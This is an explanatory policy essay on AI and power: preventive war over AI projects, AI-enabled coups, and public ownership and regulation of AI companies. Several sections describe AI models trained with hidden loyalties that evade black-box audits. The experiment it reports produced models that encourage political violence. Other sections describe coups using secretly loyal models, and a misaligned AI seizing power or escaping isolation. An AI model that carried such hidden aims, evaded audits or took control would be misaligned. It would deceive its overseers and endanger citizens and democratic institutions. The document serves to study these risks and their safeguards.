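War destroys things, so two governments can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are arguing over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whoever wins. Each expects to end up with 40 from a war, so both do better with an equal split, which gives them 50 each.

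Now suppose that by next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. The weaker state would then expect to gain nothing from a war, because its 10% chance of winning 100 would only cover its costs. The stronger state could promise today to keep sharing equally, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, and no court could enforce it. If the weaker state expects to lose nearly everything next year, it may prefer to fight now for an expected 40.

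This explains how a preventive attack can be rational even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken. Not knowing what a rival's AI can do makes the problem worse. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems, and argues that bargaining is more likely to fail because it is hard to measure what an AI can do. Two governments trying to judge each other's AI would have the same difficulty.

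Delaney suggests that the United States, as the leader in AI, might limit itself by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a limit. China would also have trouble verifying that the limit was in place, because a developer can hide a trigger in a model or train another version in secret.

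The commitment problem does not mean that the leader would use its power badly. Delaney points out that a dominant United States might decide it would do better to trade with China than to remove its government, especially if a few Chinese nuclear weapons might survive. But Chinese leaders would have to rely on every future American president reaching the same conclusion.

### An invented example: attack or wait?

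The numbers below are made up. A government has discovered a rival's project and is deciding whether to attack it. It believes the following:

- If left alone, the project has a 30% chance of making the rival dominant.
- A dominant rival has an 80% chance of treating it harshly, which would cost it 100.
- An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project.
- Limited retaliation would cost it 2.
- An attack has a 5% chance of starting a major war, which would cost it 300.

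The expected loss from waiting is 30% of 80% of 100, or 24. Attacking halves that loss to 12 but adds 2 for retaliation and 15 for the chance of a major war, for a total of 29. The government should therefore wait. The table shows what happens when some of its beliefs change.

| What the government believes | Cost of waiting | Cost of attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 24 | 29 | Wait |
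| The chance of a major war is 3% | 24 | 23 | Attack |
| The chance of a major war is 3%, but a believable promise halves the chance of harsh treatment | 12 | 17 | Wait |
| The chance of a major war is 5%, but the project has a 50% chance of making the rival dominant | 40 | 37 | Attack |

The chance of a major war matters most in this case because it multiplies the largest loss. With the other numbers unchanged, the government should attack if it estimates that chance at below about 3.3% and wait if its estimate is higher. No intelligence agency can tell 3% from 5%, so the decision would probably depend on the temperament of the people making it.

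Under MAIM, leaving data centres exposed makes a rival's threat to attack them more believable, but it also gives the rival a better reason to carry it out. In the example, if an attack has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the expected loss from attacking falls from 29 to about 22, and the government should attack. Nuclear missiles in unprotected silos created the same problem, which is why both superpowers put many of theirs on submarines.

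### When RAND researchers expect an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which a race to AGI could lead to preventive war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

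This is a difficulty for MAIM, which relies on the country that is behind to threaten the one ahead. The RAND conclusion makes sense because a country that already has AGI knows that it works and may have better weapons and defences as a result, while a country without AGI would be attacking a stronger rival over something that might never work.

There is some historical reason to doubt that states would carry out such threats. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. President Johnson's government decided against an attack, even though the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority and China could hardly have hit back at American cities. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A weaker country would probably be even more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival over software.

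In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND work that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. People who warn governments about superintelligence may therefore make a preventive attack more likely. Clark still thinks most people would prefer to inform officials. They would have good reason to, because officials who learn about superintelligence late would have to decide in a hurry.

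The American think tank CNAS recommends that US policymakers simulate a crisis to work out when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Stokes includes military strikes on data centres among the extreme options, and warns that they could lead to a general war. He also recommends preparing to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first, which looks much less dangerous than a strike.

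### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage against another country's strategic technology. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It was a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though they were not connected to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the machines that spin to enrich uranium, until many of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010.

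Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced the broken machines and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by the time of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years.

Stuxnet supports MAIM's premise that a state can damage a closely guarded project without starting a war, although American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks. It also weakens the premise that sabotage alone can stop a determined government. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, 15 years after the worm was discovered.

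Stuxnet was also a poor deterrent because it worked by deception. As long as Iranian engineers blamed faulty equipment, the sabotage could slow their work but not deter them from continuing it. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with Perimeter, which could not deter an enemy that didn't know it existed. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a victim can fear another attack without knowing who was responsible for the first, but it has to know that it was attacked.

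The Iranian precedent is weakest on escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do little damage to American territory, so American and Israeli planners could accept risks that would be reckless for the United States to take against China, or for China to take against the United States.

### Bombed data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks are strong evidence that a government at war will treat commercial data centres as targets, even in countries other than its main opponent.

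Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers are not evidence that MAIM works. Amazon rents computing from such sites to businesses and public bodies, and no public information suggests that Iran was trying to stop a superintelligence project. Iran more likely had the ordinary wartime aims of hurting an American company and putting pressure on Gulf states that host American forces. The US military was reportedly using Claude in the same war, so Iran might also have wanted to disrupt military computing, but there is no good evidence that the attacks did so.

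Iran attacked the data centres after the war had begun, when it had much less to lose from escalation. MAIM, by contrast, depends on whether a country at peace would risk starting a war to damage a data centre. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Preparing for a rival's success

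Several of the critics prefer strategies that don't require attacks on anyone's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself harder to hurt, whoever builds AGI first, by strengthening its AI industry against disruption and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack beforehand. The strategy seems sensible against moderately better AI, but it would fail if one side's system improved so quickly that no preparation helped.

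MIRI's researchers want earlier red lines, on chip factories and large data centres, because inspectors can count these much more easily than they can tell whether people or AIs are doing the research inside. Such limits would also hold back harmless uses of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, treats mutual sabotage as one possible future but recommends an agreed international halt instead, partly because sabotage keeps the peace only while each side can see and damage the other's projects.

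That requirement also conflicts with ordinary security. A project would need to be safe from terrorists and criminals but vulnerable enough that a foreign government could watch it and break in. On RAND's security scale, it would have to stay below level 5. But the models worth threatening are also the ones a developer most wants to protect, and level 5 would protect them from spies as well as saboteurs.

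Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States hides its progress, fortifies its data centres and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would keep an American victory possible. It would also put the most powerful AI in a few guarded buildings, where Congress, the courts and the public would have as much trouble as the Chinese government finding out what its controllers were doing.

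## How a small group could use AI to take power

A government that guards its best AI from foreign spies still has to worry about the few insiders who control it. Until now, taking over a country has required many people to drive the tanks, pay the salaries and run the power stations, and those people could refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to depose President Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

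AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove this check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They think a very small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and robots that can do a soldier's job. They accept that AI was far less capable than this when they wrote.

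Replacing soldiers with AI doesn't have to remove the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. A developer could train military AI to refuse them too, and it might do so more dependably than frightened conscripts. Whether the check survives therefore depends largely on whether the AI follows the leader or the law when the leader's orders conflict with the law.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and private access

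AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army buys robots during a crisis, and their developer trains them to obey both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. If the president later orders them to close the legislature, they may obey. As commander-in-chief, he would have had a respectable reason to ask for their obedience, and generals who expect a war won't want to delay the purchase while lawyers argue about unlikely cases.

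A better rule is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may both claim the law is on their side. If developers train every system to defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If each system relies on its own reading of the law, someone may find an unexpected loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules beforehand on a huge number of cases, including absurd ones, which would catch many mistakes but not all.

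An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, and do its job normally until it had a chance to help the person it really served. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI developer is the person most likely to arrange this. Today that would require skilled researchers, some of whom would probably notice or object. If AI systems did the research, the head could order them to do it instead, and each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. An army might later buy weapons that run on a descendant of those models.

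A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and a government might merge two into one. Within a developer, the chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, on the grounds that it saves him time. He could then ask it how to win over a legislature or break into an army's computers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one developer might run between 1 and 10 billion copies of an AI as able as a person, if such an AI needs no more computation than a human brain. That assumption is very uncertain, but even a millionth of that number would be 1,000 to 10,000 AI advisers available around the clock, more than most heads of state have.

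Measures against hackers can make this problem worse. Anthropic had good reasons to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but decisions like that widen the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use. Forethought therefore wants developers to share dangerous abilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors, the people who protect critical computer systems, and legislators from different parties.

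### Presidents, generals and chief executives

Heads of state, military officers and company leaders would each face a different obstacle. A president has legal authority over the army but depends on others to build the AI. A general commands troops but usually has no say in how a developer trains its models. A chief executive controls the training but has no troops, so he would have to sell the military systems that secretly obey him, hack the ones it already has, or build weapons in his own factories before anyone noticed.

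People who use AI to take power need not plan a coup from the start. A president may ask for obedient AI because he is tired of officials who obstruct him, and only think of using it against the legislature years later.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers with machines removes that protection, so these countries have the most to lose from it.

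### A coup in six steps

Forethought illustrates the danger with an invented official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers other disasters, but its approach is useful for judging such stories. Each step needs its own evidence, and blocking one essential step makes that path less likely. The table's events come from Forethought, and the other two columns are an inference.

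| What happens | What would have to be true | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project under Reeves | Congress pays for it, and the companies give up their chips and staff | Congress, the courts and the companies |
| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him | AI can do all the research, and nobody insists on keeping people | The researchers, his superiors and Congress |
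| He orders these systems to make all later models secretly loyal to him | The systems obey, and nobody else reads the records of what he asked | Anyone who reviews the records; the systems, if their training makes them refuse |
| Outside testers examine the new models and find nothing | The testers lack the access or the skill to find the loyalty | Testers who can study the training data and the inside of the models |
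| The military buys drones, tanks and communications that run on these models | No other supplier is nearly as good, or the military is in a hurry | Generals and the officials who buy weapons |
| During a foreign crisis, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state | Enough robots obey him, and human soldiers can't or won't intervene | Units with ordinary weapons; afterwards, officials and workers who refuse to cooperate |

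The evidence is strongest for the early steps. A congressional commission has recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and AI companies rely heavily on AI agents for programming. But no developer has replaced all its researchers with AI, and no army has robots that could hold a capital city.

Reeves is also much easier to stop early. A researcher who loses her job at the second step can warn Congress and risks only her career. By the last step, a colonel would have to attack machines his own side depends on, without knowing which are loyal to Reeves.

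If each of the six steps had a 50% chance of happening after the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about a 1.6% chance. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. Nobody knows the right numbers, and there are other paths to power. Congress could stop Reeves by refusing to merge the companies, but a president could still buy robots that openly obey him.

### Gaining power by legal means

Everyone would know which day Reeves broke the law by staging a coup, but a leader who gathers power slowly may never give soldiers and judges such a clear moment to resist.

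Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax office that can examine only one return in 200 could use AI to examine every return, and a minister could have it start with opposition donors. Each examination would be lawful, many would find a mistake, and the minister wouldn't have to persuade any tax inspectors to take part. Forethought also worries about AI replacing the staff of bodies meant to restrain a leader, such as election commissions. And a government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies may care less about its citizens, as has happened in some oil-rich countries.

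In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse treat takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. They expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions continue at their old speed. They calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

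The same mismatch would weaken ordinary checks on power. The four years between elections would bring as much new technology as forty years do now. A two-year court case would span twenty years' worth of technological change at today's pace, so the surveillance system in dispute might be long out of date by the time the case ended. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some protections, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people make them before this period begins. That seems right, since a leader who is already far ahead has little reason to sign such an agreement.

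Slow concentration of power is probably the more likely danger in a democracy, because it doesn't require robot soldiers or a conspiracy, but it is also harder to define. A popular government that uses AI to collect unpaid taxes is doing its job, but its opponents may still call that a power grab. One reasonable test is whether the opposition could still win the next election and undo what the government has done.

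### Amodei's list

About four weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked the groups he most feared might use AI to seize or extend power. The essay came out on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei's list, with the greatest danger first, was:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** It combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
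2. **Democracies with leading AI.** They need AI weapons and intelligence tools to defend themselves, but so few people can operate these tools that a government might get around the usual safeguards and turn them on its own citizens.
3. **Other undemocratic countries with large data centres.** Their governments could seize the data centres and run frontier models there, though they couldn't develop better ones.
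4. **AI companies.** They have the models, the data centres and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate.

He thought four uses of AI would help such groups most: armed drones that need no pilots, surveillance of everyone's communications, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon also concerned weapons and surveillance.

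Amodei called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include AI companies on his list of who might use AI to take power. He ranked them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is a good reason as long as outsiders can see what a company is doing, but secret loyalties are dangerous because they are hidden from outsiders.

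Forethought lists company leaders, along with heads of state and military officers, as the people most likely to stage a coup. Its list differs from Amodei's ranking partly because Forethought asks specifically about coups. The Chinese Communist Party already rules China, so it doesn't need a coup at home, though it could use AI to keep its power or extend it abroad. Amodei's ranking also suits Anthropic, which supports chip export controls against China. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticizes him for treating the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it. The criticism is fair, although one company dropping out probably wouldn't end the race.

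### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how likely auditors are to find a secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. With other users, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

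The loyalty was selective. It appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to trigger it, in each of the three sizes, but at most once in 100 attempts when the conversation was about a different politician.

The auditors in this experiment could talk to a model but not look inside it. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew, from only the fact that models can have hidden aims to the politician's name and the kind of conversation that triggers the loyalty. At each level, they tried five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly or letting it write both sides of a conversation, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model.

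Auditors found nothing when they didn't know who the politician was, even if they knew the trigger. They had no successes in 3,150 responses across all the altered models, though they used only ten prompts per technique at each level. Knowing who the politician was helped a little. Asking one of the models directly worked best, succeeding in 5 of 30 responses (17%), but many other combinations still produced no successes.

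Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI program that audits models by itself. It ran 20 audits of each model at each level, and couldn't reliably tell altered models from normal ones until they gave it both the politician and the trigger. Even then, false alarms were a problem, because the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its audits.

Checking the training data worked better. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying they were. In the set where one conversation in eight was harmful, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were harmful. The figure was 3 of 5 in the set with one in 16, and 1 of 3 in the set with one in 32. These samples are tiny. On average, 100 conversations from these sets would include about 12, 6 and 3 harmful ones, so Haiku probably gave its highest rating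 to fewer than half of them, though an auditor needs to find only one to start an investigation.

An earlier experiment also suggests that auditors need to do more than talk to a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

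These results don't apply directly to a robot army. Lamerton and Roger gave their models one narrow habit, whereas an AI that helped to plan a coup would have to serve its master in many situations. That would give auditors more chances to catch it, but a more capable AI might be better at recognising an audit. A skilled attacker might disguise the training data, and a chief executive could refuse to hand it over.

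Auditors could test a model for secret loyalty to one suspect after another, but this would be slow. Checking 50 suspects and 40 possible triggers, with 20 audits for each pair, would take 40,000 audits. But for military AI, the list of people who could hope to command a secretly loyal army is fairly short, and auditors could begin with the supplier's executives.

### What might defeat the plotters

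A plotter has to trust the AI with his life. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that attempting such a coup makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter can't easily use people to control the AI at the same time. OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents isolated during a test in July 2026, so a sensible plotter should be worried. But the risk may not deter every plotter, because human accomplices are unreliable too and some people who want absolute power are reckless. Forethought thinks that a coup with a misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI removed the new ruler. In that case, the AI's unreliability wouldn't have protected the rest of the country from the coup.

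Competition between developers offers better protection. As long as several developers have models of similar quality, an army can buy from more than one and have each company's models check the others' work. This would make it much harder for a developer's chief executive to use secretly loyal models to take over the army.

Competition restrains a president less, because he can choose the most willing supplier, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. A president could also merge the developers into one national project to win a race with China. Forethought concedes that such a project might be more secure and better able to invest in safety, but warns that nobody outside it would have the skill to check its models. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would force the project to work quickly and in secret, leaving the public no say.

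Soldiers might also refuse or stall when ordered to help someone take power, which robots wouldn't do unless somebody had trained them to. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, enough members got inside to vote down the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

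As long as most soldiers are human, they could probably defeat a small force of robots if they acted together. But many coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in barracks, often because officers believed the plotters had already won. Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all, falsely, that the coup has broad support. That would take much less automation than a robot army.

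### When safeguards get in a lawful government's way

Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home. Suppose an armed group with drones seizes a provincial capital. The elected government's autonomous weapons could shoot down the drones but not fire at the rebels. Human soldiers would have to retake the city, so more of them might die. But no president could use the same weapons against a peaceful protest by calling it a rebellion.

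Another proposal would require several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and might let a court veto unlawful orders. A ship's crew under attack by drones wouldn't have time to get those approvals. This problem seems manageable if larger operations need more approvals. A captain could then order the ship's defense without asking anyone, while sending thousands of robots into the capital would require several people to agree.

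Forethought wants people to be able to shut down autonomous weapons remotely, using an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But an enemy who captured the switch could disarm the whole country, and fear of being disarmed led Soviet engineers to build Perimeter. Separate switches for different units would reduce this danger, but stopping a coup that involved many units would then take longer.

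### Who would have to adopt the safeguards

Developers would have to introduce most of the technical safeguards. They could train models to refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties, keep records of what staff and executives ask the models to do, and divide training among teams so that no one person controls all of it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, rules out helping anyone, including Anthropic, to seize power illegitimately. But the company says some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, and an army is likely to want specialised models.

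Forethought also recommends that developers record a digital fingerprint of each model, a short string of characters calculated from all its weights. Changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint, so if several organisations keep copies of the original fingerprint, they can tell whether anyone has altered the model since. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the developer recorded the fingerprint. To find that, auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the inside of the model, all of which companies prefer to keep secret.

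Governments could require some of this when they buy AI. They could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure those suppliers don't all use the same developer's models to design their products. They could also put rules against coups into their contracts. A clause that allows "any lawful use" doesn't permit a coup, but in practice the government's own lawyers would decide what is lawful.

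Legislatures would have to pass laws that protect whistleblowers and make developers disclose what their unreleased models can do. Forethought wants members of every major party to get this information. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain among democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all. The United States would have to give up some of its control over the technology, and it is hard to see why a president who believes in an AI race would agree.

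A leader who wants power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act if a coup became easy but wouldn't spend years preparing one. Powerful people also have a reason to agree on safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in charge. These arguments are fairly convincing for safeguards that several institutions have to maintain together, such as buying from more than one supplier, but less so for rules that a chief executive can change alone. For that reason Forethought also wants AI companies to have strong, independent boards, though OpenAI's board was unable to keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him.

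## Who should control the companies: public ownership, self-regulation or international agreement

A weak board matters more if the company it supervises also collects a large part of a country's income. More than half of national income in the United States goes to people for their work. If AI does much of that work, the money now paid in wages for it would go to the owners of the models, the chips and the firms that use them.

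### Where the wages would go

Suppose an insurer pays 100 clerks $6 million a year, and an AI program could do the work of half of them for $500,000 in computing costs. The insurer lays off 50 clerks and saves $3 million in wages. If several developers sell equally good programs, competition pushes the price down towards $500,000. The remaining $2.5 million goes to the insurer's owners, or to its customers if insurers compete on price. But if only one developer has a program that good, it can charge $2.9 million, and the insurer still saves $100,000. The clerks lose the same amount either way, but when there is only one developer, it gets nearly all the gain.

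CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) finds meaningful concentration in chips, data centres and models. It warns that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider became "too big to fail", so important that the government would have to rescue it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a handful of technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500. That figure overstates AI's share because it includes the entire value of Apple, which mostly sells phones.

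The main doubt is whether AI will replace much labour. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to the job market from AI as of July 2026. Many economists also point out that earlier labour-saving inventions made workers more productive and increased demand for what they produced. The insurer might sell more policies at lower prices and keep all 100 clerks for work the program does badly. This argument is good if AI can do only some of a clerk's tasks, but much weaker if it can do nearly all of them, because AI would then do most of the new work too.

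### Calls for nationalisation

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other technology companies that they would be nationalised if they took people's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Futurism reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, called this a "good point". Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current course.

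Fortune (2026) relays a report that Altman had already pitched a milder option, government stakes in AI companies, to President Trump in early 2025. Under the version discussed later, companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the returns would pay for public purposes, such as a dividend for every American household.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory version on 18 June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

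Sanders presents this as a tax on the biggest companies, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that it would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Companies would also have to give the government half of any new shares they created, including shares meant as staff pay. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. This is a serious problem for Sanders, who wants the public to be able to slow AI down, because if the commissioners blocked a profitable model and share prices fell, they would cut every household's dividend.

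National security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take the AI companies without paying for them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he proposes using the Defense Production Act, but that law lets the government order goods from companies, not take ownership of them. The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so confiscation would almost certainly fail in court.

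In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI altogether and argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership. That is true, but governments have sometimes had good reason to heed those calls. By law, the US government owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium until 1964.

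### Two shares that control Anthropic

Porcaro (2026) begins *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares, each worth $2 and carrying one vote. The government could take every share for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still choose the board. The shareholders might sue for a better price, or argue that the president needed approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power.

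Anthropic's amended S-1, the filing for its public offering, describes two special shares that give their holders power over the company but no claim to its economic value. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, would hold a Class T share that lets it appoint most of the board. The Founder LLC would hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power. An investor could buy every ordinary share, for about $1.4 trillion at the company's target valuation, and still lose any vote the Founder LLC opposed.

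The government could therefore control Anthropic by taking two shares that pay their owners nothing. Courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. Porcaro thinks the government would have to pay something, because control of Anthropic has value, but that the price might be far below $1.4 trillion.

The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, and he thinks their claim to compensation might be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit. The company had also warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

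Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure and that engineers could leave. If they did, the government could still use the weights to run the current models but would struggle to train better ones. A seizure would make most sense for a government that mainly wanted to stop a project or keep it from someone else.

At some AI companies, a minority shareholder has control. The non-profit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock and appoints the whole board, and Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has 61% of the votes. These arrangements protect a company from its other investors, but they also mean that a government would have to seize less to control it.

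### Does public ownership spread power?

Public ownership would spread the income from AI, but it could easily concentrate control. If the government seized only Anthropic, the president would gain one frontier developer but still face several independent ones. If the government seized every frontier developer, it would create the kind of single project that Nathan Reeves, the plotter in Forethought's fictional scenario, used to take power.

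Sanders's commission would be safer than direct control by the president, because Congress would choose the candidates. But the commission would hold half the votes in every large AI company, so a majority of its members could block the same decision at all of them. Today, if one company agrees to help a president with mass surveillance, another can refuse.

A fund with non-voting shares could pay the same dividend without giving a few commissioners this power. The public would then have to restrain the companies through ordinary laws, which courts can review and a later Congress can change. That seems better, although it depends on Congress passing such laws.

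### Licences and bans

Representative Pramila Jayapal would leave the companies in private hands but make them ask for permission to operate. Under the plan she released on 1 October, Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the main conditions:

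- A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both.
- Its board would include a union representative, a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate.
- Executives would certify every three months, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and following the rules.
- The company would need a new approval every ten years.

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports Jayapal's plan to require public charters for AI companies. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, she points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business. Separating models from infrastructure would also split up power that nationalisation would combine. However, the plan includes a kill switch under government control, and a company that needs a vote in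 Congress to stay in business has a strong reason to please the majority. Jayapal has published a framework rather than a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, their companion bills would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded that threshold in 2023, so the pause would cover every current frontier model. The proposals would also permanently ban superintelligence.

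These ideas have had a better chance since the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Trump could also veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone takes part, so any compulsory rules in the next two years will need his signature or many Republican votes.

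### The White House accord

Trump prefers to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding (iDNES.cz, 2026). Amazon, which develops its own Nova models, did not sign.

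Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members, who include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for parts of the accord. The table combines the promises with the dates in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

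| What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|
| Monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Set up an internal team to check that these controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well | 31 December 2026 |
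| Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

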